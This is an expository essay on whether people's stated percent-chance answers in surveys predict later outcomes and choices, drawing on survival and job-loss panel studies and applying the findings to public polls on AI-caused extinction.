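# Do ordinary people's stated probabilities predict anything? Evidence from expectations surveys and its bearing on AI extinction

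## What a stated percentage might mean

A stated probability is the number from 0 to 100 that a person gives when a survey asks for the percent chance of an event. Economists have collected these numbers from the general public on a large scale since the early 1990s, mostly about private matters such as whether the respondent will reach a certain age, lose a job, or earn more next year. They have checked many of the answers against what later happened and what the respondents did. Pollsters now ask the same kind of question about artificial intelligence. In June 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked American adults for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and reported a median answer of 15%.

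A respondent's answer of 15% may be an estimate. In that case, she thinks extinction has roughly a one-in-seven chance, and this belief somewhat influences what else she believes and does. Her 15% may instead be an expressive answer, one that conveys worry, loyalty or mood rather than how likely she thinks the event is. She may find AI unsettling, or dislike the companies that build it, and giving a number somewhat above zero is how she can say so on the questionnaire.

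These readings lead to different predictions. An estimate should change when she learns a relevant fact. It should be consistent with her other answers, so she should not give extinction by 2050 a higher probability than extinction by 2100. It should also affect choices whose payoff depends on the event, such as how much she saves for old age. An expressive answer should change with her mood, or with whether her party holds power. It should be high for frightening events in general, and she should save about as much as everyone else. She might well give a different number if a wrong one cost her money.

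### The percent-chance question

The best-known version of the question comes from the Health and Retirement Study (HRS), which has followed older Americans since 1992. Interviewers first explain that zero means absolutely no chance and 100 means absolutely sure to happen, and that someone who thinks rain very unlikely tomorrow might say 10. They then ask respondents under 65, in the wording of HRS's *Section P* (2020), "What is the percent chance that you will live to be 75 or more?" They also ask these respondents about living to 85. For people aged 65 to 69 the target age is 80, and it rises in five-year steps to 100 for those aged 85 to 89. From 65 onwards the target is therefore 11 to 15 years away, soon enough for a long-running study to find out who reached it. Interviewers also ask employees for the chance that they will lose their job during the next year.

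Respondents who cannot or will not answer the first three percent-chance questions on the questionnaire get no more of them, so the published answers come from people who can at least use the scale. Respondents under 65 who say 50 to the question about reaching 75 get a follow-up question, which asks whether they think the two outcomes are about equally likely or are just unsure about the chances. Psychologists had suggested that people say 50 when they have no idea of the probability, as in "it's fifty-fifty". A 50 of that kind is neither an estimate nor an expression of mood. Other round numbers can be vague too. Charles Manski (2017), in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, points out that a person who says "30 percent" may think the chance is somewhere between 20 and 40 and be unable to be more precise.

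### Outcomes and choices as tests

Outcome validity is the degree to which stated probabilities predict whether the event later happens. It has two components, discrimination and calibration, and a set of answers can have one without the other. Answers discriminate if people who state higher probabilities experience the event more often than people who state lower ones. Answers are calibrated if each stated percentage matches the share of people stating it who experience the event, so that the event happens to 30% of those who say 30%.

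Suppose 2,000 workers state the chance that they will lose their job within a year. A thousand say 5%, and 20 of them lose their job. The other thousand say 30%, and 80 of them do. The actual rates are 2% and 8%. The answers show good discrimination, since the second group loses jobs at four times the rate of the first, but they are poorly calibrated. The first group overstates its risk by a factor of 2.5 and the second by a factor of nearly four. An employer or a bank that knew these figures could still use the next worker's answer of 30% by treating it as 8%.

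If all 2,000 workers say 5% and 100 of them lose their jobs, the answers are perfectly calibrated, but they don't show which workers were at greater risk.

A common way to combine calibration and discrimination is to score each respondent by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The workers who split between 5% and 30% average 0.0713, while the workers who all say 5% average 0.0475, even though their answers don't show who is at risk. The split answers score worse because the 30% group overstates its risk by so much that this outweighs the benefit of distinguishing the groups. Had the groups said 2% and 8%, they would have averaged 0.0466, slightly better than if everyone had said 5%. Which component matters depends on the use. A researcher who wants to know why some workers save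 more than others needs discrimination. Someone who wants to know whether a danger stands at 15% or at 1.5% needs calibration, even if the answers discriminate well.

Behavioral validity is the degree to which people's stated probabilities correlate with choices that make sense only if they believe those probabilities. For example, a worker who believes she has a 30% chance of losing her job has a reason to put off buying a car that she wouldn't have if she said 30% only to complain about her boss.

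Kettlewell (2021), *The informational content of subjective expectations for health service use*, examined both kinds of validity among 1,528 Australian adults who had stated their chances of visiting hospitals, dentists, physiotherapists and other providers. The stated chances closely followed patterns of observed use. They also helped predict the decision to buy private health insurance, even after accounting for past use and other characteristics. The insurance result is more telling because people pay for insurance with their own money. The comparison with use is weaker than a test against later visits, because Kettlewell compared the answers with past visits and with visits predicted by a statistical model, and people can match their past visits by remembering them.

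### How economists came to ask

For decades economists taught their students to believe what people do, not what they say, so they would have dismissed stated probabilities and inferred beliefs from choices instead. But a choice reflects both beliefs and preferences. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates the problem with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half. Experimenters had read this as a taste for fairness, but a wholly selfish proposer who expects low offers to be refused will also offer half. Manski combines two sets of preferences with three sets of beliefs to get six types of proposer, four of which make the same even offer. The offer alone therefore can't distinguish those four types, but asking proposers what they expect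 might help.

The distrust goes back to the annual Survey of Consumer Finances, which the Federal Reserve Board began to fund in the 1940s. Interviewers from the University of Michigan asked questions such as "do you think you people will be making more money or less money" a year from now. In 1955 a committee appointed by the Board reported that such answers, apart from stated plans to buy, had doubtful predictive value. George Katona, the leading defender of the Michigan surveys, replied that they helped predict aggregate consumer behavior even if they failed for individuals. A contentious conference at the National Bureau of Economic Research followed in 1960. Thomas Juster then found, in an intensive 1964 study, that the verbal answers did little to predict what individual households did. By the mid-1960s mainstream opinion had turned firmly against expectations data of every kind. Manski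 later looked for the scientific basis of this hostility and found it "meager".

In 1966 Juster argued that a consumer who says "yes, I intend to buy a car" means only that the probability is high enough for "yes" to be more accurate than "no", so a yes can mean anything from a slight lean to near certainty. He therefore gave households a scale of phrases paired with odds, from "almost no chance" (1 in 100) through "good possibility" (6 in 10) to "practically certain" (99 in 100), and found that their answers predicted purchases better than plain intentions did. Some market researchers adopted the idea, but economists didn't take it up for about 25 years.

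Its revival rested on the argument that the old evidence against vague questions with verbal answers implied nothing about precise questions with numerical answers. Dominitz and Manski (1994) made this argument in *Using Expectations Data to Study Subjective Income Expectations*, while accepting the criticism of the vague questions. To test whether the public could answer in numbers, they added a module, the Survey of Economic Expectations, to a national telephone survey in early 1993. Interviewers asked for the percent chance that the household's income over the next 12 months would fall below each of four increasing sums. Of 622 respondents, 437 (70%) gave usable answers to all four questions, while only 63% disclosed what their household had earned in the past year. Some respondents did struggle, including fifteen who gave the same number between 0 and 100 for all four sums, which is hard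 to reconcile with a considered view of one's income. Dominitz and Manski dropped them, along with others whose answers did not vary.

Most people use the whole scale, in steps of 5 or 10, although sceptics had also predicted that respondents would use only 0, 50 and 100.

Many people prefer to describe their beliefs in words, but researchers ask for numbers partly because words mean different things to different people. The General Social Survey, a long-running American study, asks workers whether losing their job is "very likely", "fairly likely", "not too likely" or "not at all likely", and one worker's "fairly likely" may be another's "not too likely". In a pilot before the presidential election of 2000, Manski put a verbal and a numerical question about voting to the same 50 people in Evanston, Illinois. Ten said that they would "probably" vote. Asked for a percent chance, one of the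 ten said 40, another said 78, and six said 100. Fifty people in one town prove little about the country, but their answers show that people can use the same word for very different probabilities. Numbers also let researchers check whether a person's answers obey the rules of probability, and compare them with how often the event occurs.

None of this shows that a respondent means the number she gives. Surveys don't pay people for honest or careful answers. Dominitz and Manski replied that the same objection applies to questions about past income, whose answers economists routinely use. They are right that both kinds of answer should be held to the same standard, but that doesn't resolve the doubt. Researchers can still judge whether the answers are sensible and consistent with one another, a standard they call face validity. Hurd and McGarry did this for the HRS in *Evaluation of the Subjective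 Probabilities of Survival in the Health and Retirement Study*, asking whether the survival answers "behave like probabilities". Manski reviews the wider literature and concludes that face validity is usually high when the question concerns a well-defined event that matters in the respondent's own life.

Answers also persist to some extent. When a survey asked Americans twice, six months apart, for the chance that a stock fund would gain value, people whose first answers differed by 10 points gave second answers that differed by about 4 points on average. Purely random answers would not show this pattern, but answers that reflected a lasting temperament would, so persistence alone is not evidence that people are giving estimates rather than expressive answers.

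The exceptions matter more here than the rule. American teenagers greatly overestimated their chance of dying within the next year, compared with life tables. Adults in the 1994 Survey of Economic Expectations overestimated their risk of burglary. Men put the chance of being burgled in the coming year at 16% on average, although only 5% had been burgled in the year before, and for women the figures were 17% and 3%. Manski considers whether such respondents confuse how likely an event is with how bad it would be, but he doesn't settle the question. One difficulty he notes is that respondents to the same survey weren't similarly pessimistic about losing a job or going without health insurance, which are arguably as traumatic as a burglary.

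Such a mixture can still be meaningful. The financial economist John Cochrane has suggested that people who forecast financial returns may weight each outcome by how much an extra dollar would matter to them if it happened. In his words, "Treat painful outcomes as if they were more probable than they are in fact." Suppose a person believes a disaster has a 5% chance of happening, and an extra dollar would matter three times as much to her if it did. Her weighted answer is 0.05 × 3 divided by (0.05 × 3 + 0.95), or about 14%. That figure is too high as a forecast, but it is the right one for deciding how much insurance to buy. Her insurance purchases could not distinguish her from someone who believes the chance is 14% and gives no extra weight to disasters. In 2017 Manski knew of no research that had tested whether people answer this way.

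### Why extinction allows no outcome test

Extinction caused by AI is an unresolvable event because, if it happened, nobody would remain to check the forecast or collect on a bet. Each of the 2,000 workers above either loses a job or does not, whereas all respondents share the same outcome on extinction. People who say 30% therefore cannot experience it more often than people who say 5%, so discrimination has no meaning here. There is also no life table or past rate to compare with the average answer.

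Humanity's survival to 2101 would not help much in judging these answers either. It would refute only people who had said 100%. Someone who says 1% gives survival a 99% chance and someone who says 15% gives it an 85% chance, so survival would favour the first answer over the second by a factor of less than 1.2.

Paying respondents for accuracy fails for a related reason. Economists have devised rewards, called proper scoring rules, under which an honest answer pays best. One of them pays a respondent 1 − (p − y)², where p is her stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If she believes the chance is q and cares only about her expected winnings, she does best by stating p = q. Manski observes that such a rule works only if the researcher can verify what happened, which is sometimes impossible in principle. If the event is extinction, the respondent can spend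 her reward only if humanity survives, so her expected gain is (1 − q)(1 − p²). She maximizes this by stating p = 0, whatever she believes, unless she is certain of extinction.

Other kinds of evidence remain. Researchers can check how accurate the public's percentages are for events that do resolve, and whether they vary with the facts or with party and mood. They can also look at what people do. If people who state a high chance of extinction make sacrifices that would be foolish unless they believed it, that is evidence that they mean it. If they keep paying into their pensions, that is much weaker evidence that they don't, because a person who sincerely believes in a 15% chance of extinction also believes in an 85% chance of needing the pension.

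## Panel studies of survival: stated chances set against deaths and retirement choices

Economists can check a stated chance of survival against death records. The Americans who first answered the HRS survival questions in 1992 were mostly in their fifties, and nearly all of them have since either reached 75 or died younger. Researchers first compared the answers with official averages, then with deaths over the next two years, and much later with who had reached 75. The answers looked less accurate the longer researchers followed the respondents.

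### Official averages and known risks

The official averages come from life tables, which list for each age the share of people who die before their next birthday. Multiplying the survival rates for each age from 55 to 74 gives a 55-year-old's chance of reaching 75. In 1995 Hurd and McGarry compared life-table figures with the answers of about 6,800 respondents aged 51 to 61. The average stated chance of reaching 75 was 65%, compared with 68% in the 1990 life table. For reaching 85, the figures were 43% and 36%. The averages at 75 were close partly because men's and women's errors offset each other. Men said 62%, compared with 60% in the table, and women said 66%, compared with 75%. Respondents therefore understated the gap between the sexes, which was 4 points in their answers and 15 in the table.

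Seventy percent of people gave a lower chance of living to 85 than to 75, and only 2.5% gave a higher one, which is logically impossible. Another 9% said they were certain to reach both ages.

Differences between groups of respondents are better evidence than overall averages, since many vague answers of 50 and 100 could average 65 by luck. Current smokers put their chance of reaching 75 at 60%, and people who had never smoked put it at 67%. The poorest quarter by wealth averaged 57% and the richest quarter 70%. Men who called their health poor averaged 34%, against 75% for men who called it excellent. Answers even matched what epidemiologists reported at the time about drinking, as people who had one or two drinks a day gave higher chances (68%) than abstainers (61%) or people who had five or more (55%).

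Mood could explain some of this, since poor and sick people may be gloomier about everything. It is a weaker explanation for why the answers also varied with parents' ages at death. Respondents whose mother died between 51 and 64 gave themselves a 57% chance of reaching 75, compared with 68% for those whose mother lived to 85 or beyond. The stated chance of reaching 75 varied most with whether the mother had survived past 75, and the stated chance of reaching 85 varied most with whether she had survived past 85.

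Respondents did misjudge one large risk. Former smokers gave themselves almost the same chances of survival as people who had never smoked, yet their death rate over the next two years was about 53% higher, with other measured factors held equal.

### Deaths within two years, and private knowledge

That death rate comes from *The Predictive Validity of Subjective Probabilities of Survival* (Hurd and McGarry, 2002), which followed 11,090 HRS respondents, aged 46 to 65 at the first interview, to the second interview about two years later. By then 183 had died, 10,642 were alive, and the status of the other 265 was unknown. At the first interview, those who later died had put their chance of reaching 75 at 45% on average, while the survivors had put it at 65%. Among those who died, 43% had given a chance of 40% or less, compared with 11% of the survivors.

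The answers therefore distinguish people at higher risk of dying from people at lower risk, even though the question was about an age 15 or 20 years off for most respondents. Two-year death rates fell almost steadily as the stated chance rose from 10% to 100%. But people who answered zero died somewhat less often than people who answered 10%. Hurd and McGarry suspect that some of them misunderstood the question, although the difference is small enough to be chance.

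Some people know they are ill and die sooner, so Hurd and McGarry tested whether respondents also had private knowledge, meaning knowledge of their own prospects that a researcher with a list of their illnesses and habits would lack. They estimated a logit model, which relates the odds of dying to several factors at once, and controlled for income, wealth, age, sex, race, marriage, schooling, nine diseases, smoking and weight. With these held equal, a respondent certain of reaching 75 had 64% lower odds of dying within two years than one who gave herself no chance (coefficient −1.03, standard error 0.25). When they added the respondent's rating of her own health on a five-point scale, the coefficient shrank to −0.60 (standard error 0.26), which means 45% lower odds and is still distinguishable from zero.

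Few pairs of respondents differ by the full 100 points. Survivors' stated chances averaged 20 points higher than those of people who died, and in the model with self-rated health, a difference of that size goes with only about 11% lower odds of dying. People who called their health poor had nearly six times the odds of dying of people who called it excellent. Adding the stated chance to the model without self-rated health improved its fit by 7%, but from a very low level, since even all the factors together explained little about who would die in so short a time.

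The smaller coefficient probably understates how much of this is private knowledge, because self-rated health already contains some. But the model left out the ages at which respondents' parents had died. Respondents clearly took those ages into account, and an insurer could ask for them, so part of what looks private may be family history.

### What respondents did with news

People's estimates should change when they learn something relevant. About 115 respondents learned between the two interviews that they had cancer, and this lowered their stated chance of reaching 75 by 11 points. Hurd and McGarry could not distinguish the effect of any of the eight other diagnoses from zero on its own, but together these diagnoses clearly lowered the stated chance of reaching 85. A new heart attack lowered the stated chance of reaching 75 by less than 3 points on average. This weak response is odd,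 because a past heart attack nearly doubled the odds of dying within two years in the model without self-rated health. But there were only a couple of hundred new heart attacks, so the true response could have been larger.

A parent's death also changed people's answers. Women whose mother died before 75 lowered their stated chance of reaching 75 by 12 points and of reaching 85 by 20. If the mother died between 75 and 84, they lowered only their chance of reaching 85, by about 8 points. The sample included only about 40 of the early deaths, but the same pattern had appeared in the first interviews, and grief does not easily explain it. A parent's death had no detectable effect on how respondents rated their current health, as expected if the survival answers reflect beliefs about the future rather than current health.

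Respondents who lost a husband or wife lowered their stated chance of reaching 75 by 9 points, although a spouse's death carries no genetic information about their own lifespan. The drop may have been reasonable, since bereavement does appear to raise mortality, but it may equally have come from grief, and we can't tell which from the data. The death of a brother or sister, which does carry genetic information, did not change respondents' estimates.

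In 2006 HRS interviewers asked some respondents how many out of 100 people of their age and sex would reach a certain age, read out the figure from the official life table, and then asked again for their own chance. *Subjective Survival Probabilities in the Health and Retirement Study* (Elder, 2007) reports that respondents under 65 had underestimated the official figure by roughly 10 points on average, so it was good news for most of them. Yet for each point by which the official figure exceeded their guess, the 590 respondents under 65 raised their own stated chance by only 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The 712 older respondents did not react either.

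Respondents did change their answers, but the changes had little to do with the figure they had heard. People who had started high came down and people who had started low went up, by about half a point for each point of the first answer. Some of this movement is unavoidable on a scale that ends at 0 and 100, but random error in the answers would also produce it. Elder concludes that people use beliefs about their own survival to guess the survival of others, and not the reverse. If so, a respondent can learn from her mother's death and still not use a population average. Her answer would then reflect her own circumstances, but its level would not be tied to the population average.

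### Who reached 75

The lack of an anchor matters for calibration, which nobody could test properly until enough respondents had passed 75. In *Who Can Predict Their Own Demise?*, Bago d'Uva, Erdogan-Ciftci and colleagues (2017) took 6,758 HRS respondents aged 54 to 65 in 1992 and checked later interviews and the national death register to find out who had lived to 75. On average, respondents had given themselves a 64% chance of reaching that age, and 73% did. Men underestimated their chances by 5 points (63% against 68%) and women by 13 points (65% against 78%).

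The average squared gap between respondents' answers and the outcomes was 0.259, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored if they had all said 50%. If they had all given the share who actually survived, 73%, they would have scored 0.198. Bago d'Uva and colleagues rightly point out that nobody could have known that share in 1992, but if everyone had given the 68% in the life table of the time, the score would have been about 0.200.

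Yet the answers did contain information. Respondents who reached 75 had given chances 9 points higher, on average, than those who died before that age. If we pick one survivor and one non-survivor at random, there is a 58% chance that the survivor gave the higher answer, compared with 50% from guessing. The gap was about twice as large, at 20 points, in the earlier comparison between people who died within two years and people who did not. Many who die that soon are probably already ill when they answer, whereas someone who will die at 72 may feel well at 57.

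The average squared gap splits into parts that show how answers can discriminate and still score so badly. With p for the stated probability and y for the outcome (1 for reaching 75, 0 for dying earlier),

average of (p − y)² = variance of y + (average p − average y)² + variance of p − 2 × covariance of p and y.

For the whole sample, the parts are 0.198 + 0.008 + 0.090 − 0.036, which sum to 0.259, allowing for rounding. The first part is the uncertainty about who survives, and the second is the small error from being too pessimistic on average. Most of the error that respondents add comes from the third part, the variance of their answers. Their answers cover the whole scale, but the covariance is far too small for that spread to match real differences in their prospects.

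Dividing the covariance (0.018) by the variance of the answers (0.090) gives 0.20, so an extra 10 points of stated chance went with about 2 extra points of actual survival. On the straight line that best fits these figures, people who said 30% reached 75 about 66% of the time, and people who said 90% did so about 78% of the time. People who gave higher chances were more likely to survive, but the differences between their answers were five times too large. Someone who knew this line could use it to correct every answer and score 0.194, slightly better than the 0.198 from giving everyone the same chance.

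Accuracy also varied a good deal between groups in figures from Bago d'Uva and colleagues. The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had given a higher answer than a randomly chosen non-survivor, so 50% is no better than chance.

| Group | Average stated chance of reaching 75 | Share who reached 75 | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, no high school diploma | 58% | 61% | 57% |
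| Men, high school diploma | 63% | 68% | 59% |
| Men, some college | 66% | 69% | 55% |
| Men, college degree | 69% | 79% | 55% |
| Women, no high school diploma | 59% | 69% | 52% |
| Women, high school diploma | 65% | 80% | 61% |
| Women, some college | 71% | 84% | 60% |
| Women, college degree | 74% | 86% | 53% |

People's average stated chances of survival rise with education, as actual survival does. Among women, the gap in stated chances between the least and the most educated is nearly as large as the gap in actual survival, and among men it is about three fifths as large. Within education groups, the answers predict survival much less well. Among women without a diploma, they were no better than chance at predicting who would survive. The same is formally true of women with a college degree, but only about 60 of those 431 women died before 75, too few for a firm conclusion.

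Men with degrees were the most pessimistic men, understating their chances of survival by 10 points on average, yet they had the best score of any group of men. Men without a diploma were only 3 points too low on average because some were wildly optimistic and others wildly pessimistic, so their large individual errors largely cancelled out.

### How much is random error

Asking the same people twice helps to show how much of the variation in answers is random. *Test-Retest Reliability of Subjective Survival Expectations* (de Bresser, 2016) compared the answers Dutch respondents gave in two surveys within a month. The correlations were between 0.5 and 0.7, about the same as for questions about life satisfaction, and were lower among people over 65. Most respondents' chances of survival can't have changed much within a month, so 30 to 50% of the variation was probably error.

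Random error of this kind weakens every relation measured with the answers (statisticians call this attenuation). If 60% of the variation is stable and the rest is error, dividing a measured slope by 0.6 gives the slope for the stable part, so the 0.20 above becomes 0.33. This correction is rough because it applies a Dutch figure to American data, but it suggests that error explains some of the poor calibration, though not most of it. Even the stable part of people's answers varies too widely, perhaps because it reflects lasting optimism and pessimism as well as knowledge.

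People's stated life expectancy also depends on the question format. Rappange, van Exel and Brouwer (2016), in *A short note on measuring subjective life expectancy*, asked a representative Dutch sample two kinds of question. Respondents' stated chances of reaching several ages implied an average lifespan of 83.6 years, but when they named the age they expected to reach, the average was 80.2. A bias of a few years in either direction may therefore come from the question rather than from people's beliefs. Answers in both formats had similar associations with respondents' characteristics, so the choice of question seems to distort calibration more than comparisons between groups.

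### Mortality that rises with age

People seem not to account for how the danger of dying grows with age, and this error is too regular to be noise. In 1992 the annual hazard for American men, meaning the chance that a man alive at a given age dies within a year, was under 2% at 65 and over 12% at 85. Elder tested whether respondents' answers reflect this rise. If the annual hazard were constant at λ, a 65-year-old would have a (1 − λ)¹⁰ chance of living ten more years and a (1 − λ)²⁰ chance of living twenty more, which is the square of the first. If the hazard rises, the second chance should be well below the square.

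Men aged 65 gave themselves on average a 67% chance of reaching 75 and a 48% chance of reaching 85. These answers imply an annual hazard that falls slightly, from about 4% in the first decade to about 3.3% in the second. In the life table their chances were 74% and 33%, which implies a rise from 3% to 7.6%. Elder also found that 46% of the 817 individuals aged 65 who answered both questions gave a chance for 85 at or above the square of their chance for 75, which implies a constant or falling hazard. When he tried to remove random error using the same people's answers from other years, the results moved closer to a constant hazard, but still well short of the rise in the life tables.

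Respondents are therefore too pessimistic about reaching the nearer age and too optimistic about reaching the further one. The optimism becomes extreme among the very old. HRS respondents in their late eighties gave themselves a 31% chance of living another 11 to 15 years, but only 9% were alive 11 years later. Their answers also barely distinguished those who survived, who had said 34%, from those who died, who had said 31%. Among respondents who had been in their late sixties, survivors had said 59% and those who died had said 47%.

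People do learn some of this as they age. Among respondents under 66, their answers about reaching 75 and 85 imply a median chance of 70% that someone who reaches 75 will reach 85. Respondents in their early seventies, asked directly about reaching 85, gave a median of 50%.

Because of this error, life tables can predict deaths better than people's own answers, although they use little more than age and sex. Among HRS respondents over 65, Elder found that life tables explained about 11% of the variation in survival, on a rough measure, and stated chances about 2%. Elder (2013) extended the comparison to 15 years of data in *The Predictive Validity of Subjective Mortality Expectations* and found that the answers were substantially less accurate than life tables over a wide range of ages.

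This result is strong evidence against replacing life tables with surveys. It is weaker evidence against the idea of private knowledge, which concerns whether people's answers add information to the life table. They did in Elder's earlier estimates, where among people over 65 with the same life-table chance of survival, those who stated a chance 10 percentage points higher were 1.4 percentage points more likely to survive the years covered by the study.

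### Forecasting for a whole generation

Perozek (2008), in *Using Subjective Expectations to Forecast Longevity*, makes the more ambitious claim that people's answers contain information about future mortality that official forecasters lack. She argues that individuals are uniquely placed to predict their own deaths because they know their family history and habits. She reasons that averaging many people's answers may therefore reveal coming trends that extrapolating past death rates would miss.

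Her working paper of the same title (2005) describes the method. For each HRS respondent aged 52 or 57 in 1992, Perozek took the stated chances of reaching 75 and 85, added a near-zero chance of reaching 110, and fitted a smooth survival curve to the three points. She then averaged the curves to calculate life expectancy. For the 395 men aged 52, she obtained 28.2 further years. Actuaries at the Social Security Administration, which runs the American state pension, had forecast 25.9 years for such men in 1992 and raised this to 26.7 in 2004. For the 472 women aged 52, she obtained 29.9 years, while the actuaries had forecast 30.9 and later lowered this to 30.4. Both revisions brought the official forecasts closer to the survey estimates. They also narrowed the forecast gap between the sexes from 5 years to 3.7, compared with 1.7 in the survey estimates.

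Getting the direction right for both sexes is impressive because the revisions went opposite ways, and the same happened for people aged 57. But the forecasts for the two ages come from the same actuaries and trends, so this amounts to little more than two correct predictions, which guessing would produce one time in four.

Hurd and McGarry also offer a more mundane explanation of why men and women gave such similar answers. People may judge their chances by the deaths they see among both men and women, and fail to adjust fully for their own sex. Respondents who did this would have predicted a narrowing gap between the sexes whether or not it was going to narrow.

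The women's forecast favours the more mundane explanation. Women aged 52 put their chance of reaching 75 at 68%, while the actuaries had put it at 74.7%. In 2004 the actuaries raised their figure to 75.2%, slightly further from the women's answers. Official life expectancy fell only because the actuaries had lowered their survival estimates for women past 85. Women in the sample of Bago d'Uva and colleagues later reached 75 far more often than they had expected.

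If respondents could foresee gains in longevity, later generations should have given higher chances of survival. Elder compared HRS respondents aged 55 to 65 between 1992 and 2004. Over that period, the official chance of reaching 75 for this age group rose from 70% to 76%, while the average answer rose from 64% to 65%.

### Retirement, saving and investment

People who expect to live long have reason to save more, work longer, delay claiming a pension that pays more per month if claimed later, and buy an annuity, which pays an income until death in return for a lump sum. These choices cost money if the belief behind them is wrong, so they are a fair test of whether respondents act on the percentages they state.

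Bago d'Uva and colleagues use a simple model to examine what happens when people act on their stated survival chances. Insurance against a long life costs C, and a person who lives long without it loses L, so she should buy it if her chance of living long is at least C/L. If the cost is 70 and the loss is 100, she should buy at 70% or above. A woman who believed the average female answer of 65% would decline, while one who used the actual survival rate of 78% would buy. They find that for almost every value of C/L, respondents would have done better using their group's survival rate than their own stated chances. The model covers only yes-or-no choices of this kind, and a real annuity decision involves many other factors.

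There is little evidence that people act on their stated chances of survival. Of the three studies Elder cites, one found no association between these chances and how fast people ran down their assets after retirement, one had mixed results for retirement and wealth, and one had mixed results for when people claimed Social Security. *Do subjective expectations of survival affect retirement intentions?* reports preliminary results from a Dutch panel of 1,675 older workers and spouses, in which stated chances of reaching 75 or 95 helped predict retirement intentions even after accounting for health and finances. But intentions are a weaker test than retirement itself. A person who feels old and tired may give a low chance of survival and say she wants to stop working, without basing either answer on the other.

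In his own analysis of investments, Elder found that people who gave themselves a better chance of survival held more of their wealth in stocks, but most of the difference disappeared after he adjusted for other characteristics. In standard theory, people with more years ahead are better able to wait out a fall in stock prices. HRS respondents who put their chance of reaching 75 below 10% held about 9% of their wealth in stocks and mutual funds, compared with about 19% for those who said 90 to 99%. Elder fitted a straight line to the unadjusted data, and the share in stocks rose along it by 11 percentage points between a stated chance of zero and one of 100%, although people who actually answered 100% held a smaller share than those who said 90 to 99%. Allowing for education, race and household composition cut the estimate to 5 points, and also removing the tendency of richer people to own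 more stocks cut it to 2.1 points. He calls this only marginally important in economic terms, though it is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Elder worries that mental ability explains part of the raw relation, since it helps people both to answer probability questions and to invest. Almost all Americans aged 13 to 16 survive the next five years, but he found that those with higher aptitude test scores gave higher chances of doing so. Actual death risks differed far too little between high and low scorers to justify this. The remaining 2.1 points could also reflect optimism, since an optimistic person may expect both a long life and a rising stock market, and would then own more stocks without considering her investment horizon.

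Random error in the stated chances biases the estimate in the opposite direction, making the measured effect of beliefs on choices smaller than the true one. The rough correction for attenuation used above would raise the estimate from 2.1 points to 3.5, which is still a modest difference between people who see no chance of reaching 75 and people who are certain they will.

Saving fits the pattern of errors better than the other choices do. Heimer and co-authors reported in 2015, in a study summarised by Bago d'Uva and colleagues, that pessimism about survival at younger ages explains why people save too little before retirement, and that optimism at older ages explains why they then don't run down their wealth in the way that would be best for them. Elder found the same two errors in the survey answers. If this account is right, people act on the survival beliefs they report, including the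 mistaken ones.

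## Panel studies of job loss: stated chances set against employment records and spending

A worker who states her chance of losing her job within the next year will know the outcome by the end of that year. Researchers can ask her again each year to see whether her errors persist.

### Who lost their jobs

Stephens (2004), in *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior*, used the HRS question about the chance of losing one's job in the next year. The answers helped predict who lost a job even after controlling for demographic characteristics usually associated with job loss. People who later lost their jobs had put the chance at 32% on average, and an answer 10 percentage points higher went with a job-loss rate 1.2 to 1.5 points higher. Dias da Silva, Rusinova and Weißler give both figures in *Consumption effects of job loss expectations*, a 2023 European Central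 Bank paper.

Their own data come from the bank's survey of consumers in Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. The survey asks employees for the percent chance that they will lose their current job within three months, then asks three months later whether they are still in work. From 2020 to early 2023 it collected 48,816 pairs of answers and outcomes from workers aged 25 to 59, of whom 2,056 had left employment by the next interview. Those who left had put their chance of losing their job at 25% on average, compared with 9% for those who stayed in work. But 26% of those who left had given themselves no chance of losing their job and another 10% had said less than 5%, while nearly 10% had been certain they would lose it.

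Both studies relied on workers to report their own job losses, and workers may forget a short spell without work or be ashamed to report it. Pettinicchi and Vellekoop (2019), in *Job Loss Expectations, Durable Consumption and Household Finances*, avoided this by linking two Dutch surveys to the monthly payroll records the government uses to calculate unemployment benefits. About 85% of respondents agreed to the link, which gave 19,670 answers from 2010 to 2016. The surveys asked about the next 12 months, and the records show what happened to each worker's contract in the same months.

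Pettinicchi and Vellekoop report that a stated chance of job loss one point higher went with a 0.89-point higher chance of losing the contract and a 1.46-point higher chance of drawing unemployment benefits. These figures can't be right as stated, because the second would raise a worker's chance of unemployment by 146 points as her answer went from 0 to 100. They look like raw coefficients from a probit model, which must be converted to probabilities using the normal curve. Once converted, they imply that about 17% of workers who answered zero lost their contract within the year, compared with just under half of those who answered 100. For unemployment with benefits, the rates are roughly 2% and 25%. These conversions are approximate, but they fit the paper's graph, in which job loss rises with the stated chance but stays far below it at the top of the scale.

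In the Dutch records, workers' answers about job loss predicted unemployment best and a move to another firm less well, and had no detectable relation to getting a new contract with the same employer. This is what we would expect if workers understood the question and tried to answer it, since few people would call a renewed contract a lost job.

In *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, Penrose and La Cava (2021) used a long-running annual panel of Australian households. They too found that workers' stated chances of losing their jobs in the coming year predicted job loss beyond what their observed characteristics could. A stated chance 10 percentage points higher went with a job loss rate 1 to 1.8 points higher. For each of the four studies, the table shows how much more often workers lost their jobs if they had said 50% rather than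 zero. If the answers were calibrated, the last column would be 50 points in every row.

| Study | Workers | Period asked about | Extra job loss at 50% compared with 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephens | Americans over 50 | 12 months | 6 to 7.5 points |
| Penrose and La Cava | Australians | 12 months | 5 to 9 points |
| Dias da Silva and colleagues | Six euro area countries | 3 months | 3 to 6 points |
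| Pettinicchi and Vellekoop | Dutch | 12 months | about 14 points |

The Dutch figure is probably higher because payroll records contain fewer mistakes than people's memories, and because they count every contract that ends, including temporary ones whose end date the worker knew in advance. By 2016 about a quarter of Dutch employees had a temporary or otherwise flexible contract.

### Overstated risk

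Penrose and La Cava found that Australians overstated their risk of losing their jobs whatever chance they gave, and by more when they gave a higher chance. Counting voluntary departures as job losses did not close the gap. In the euro area, workers put their chance of losing their jobs within three months at about 10% on average, while about 4% left employment in that time. Workers overstated their risk in all six countries and at every level of income.

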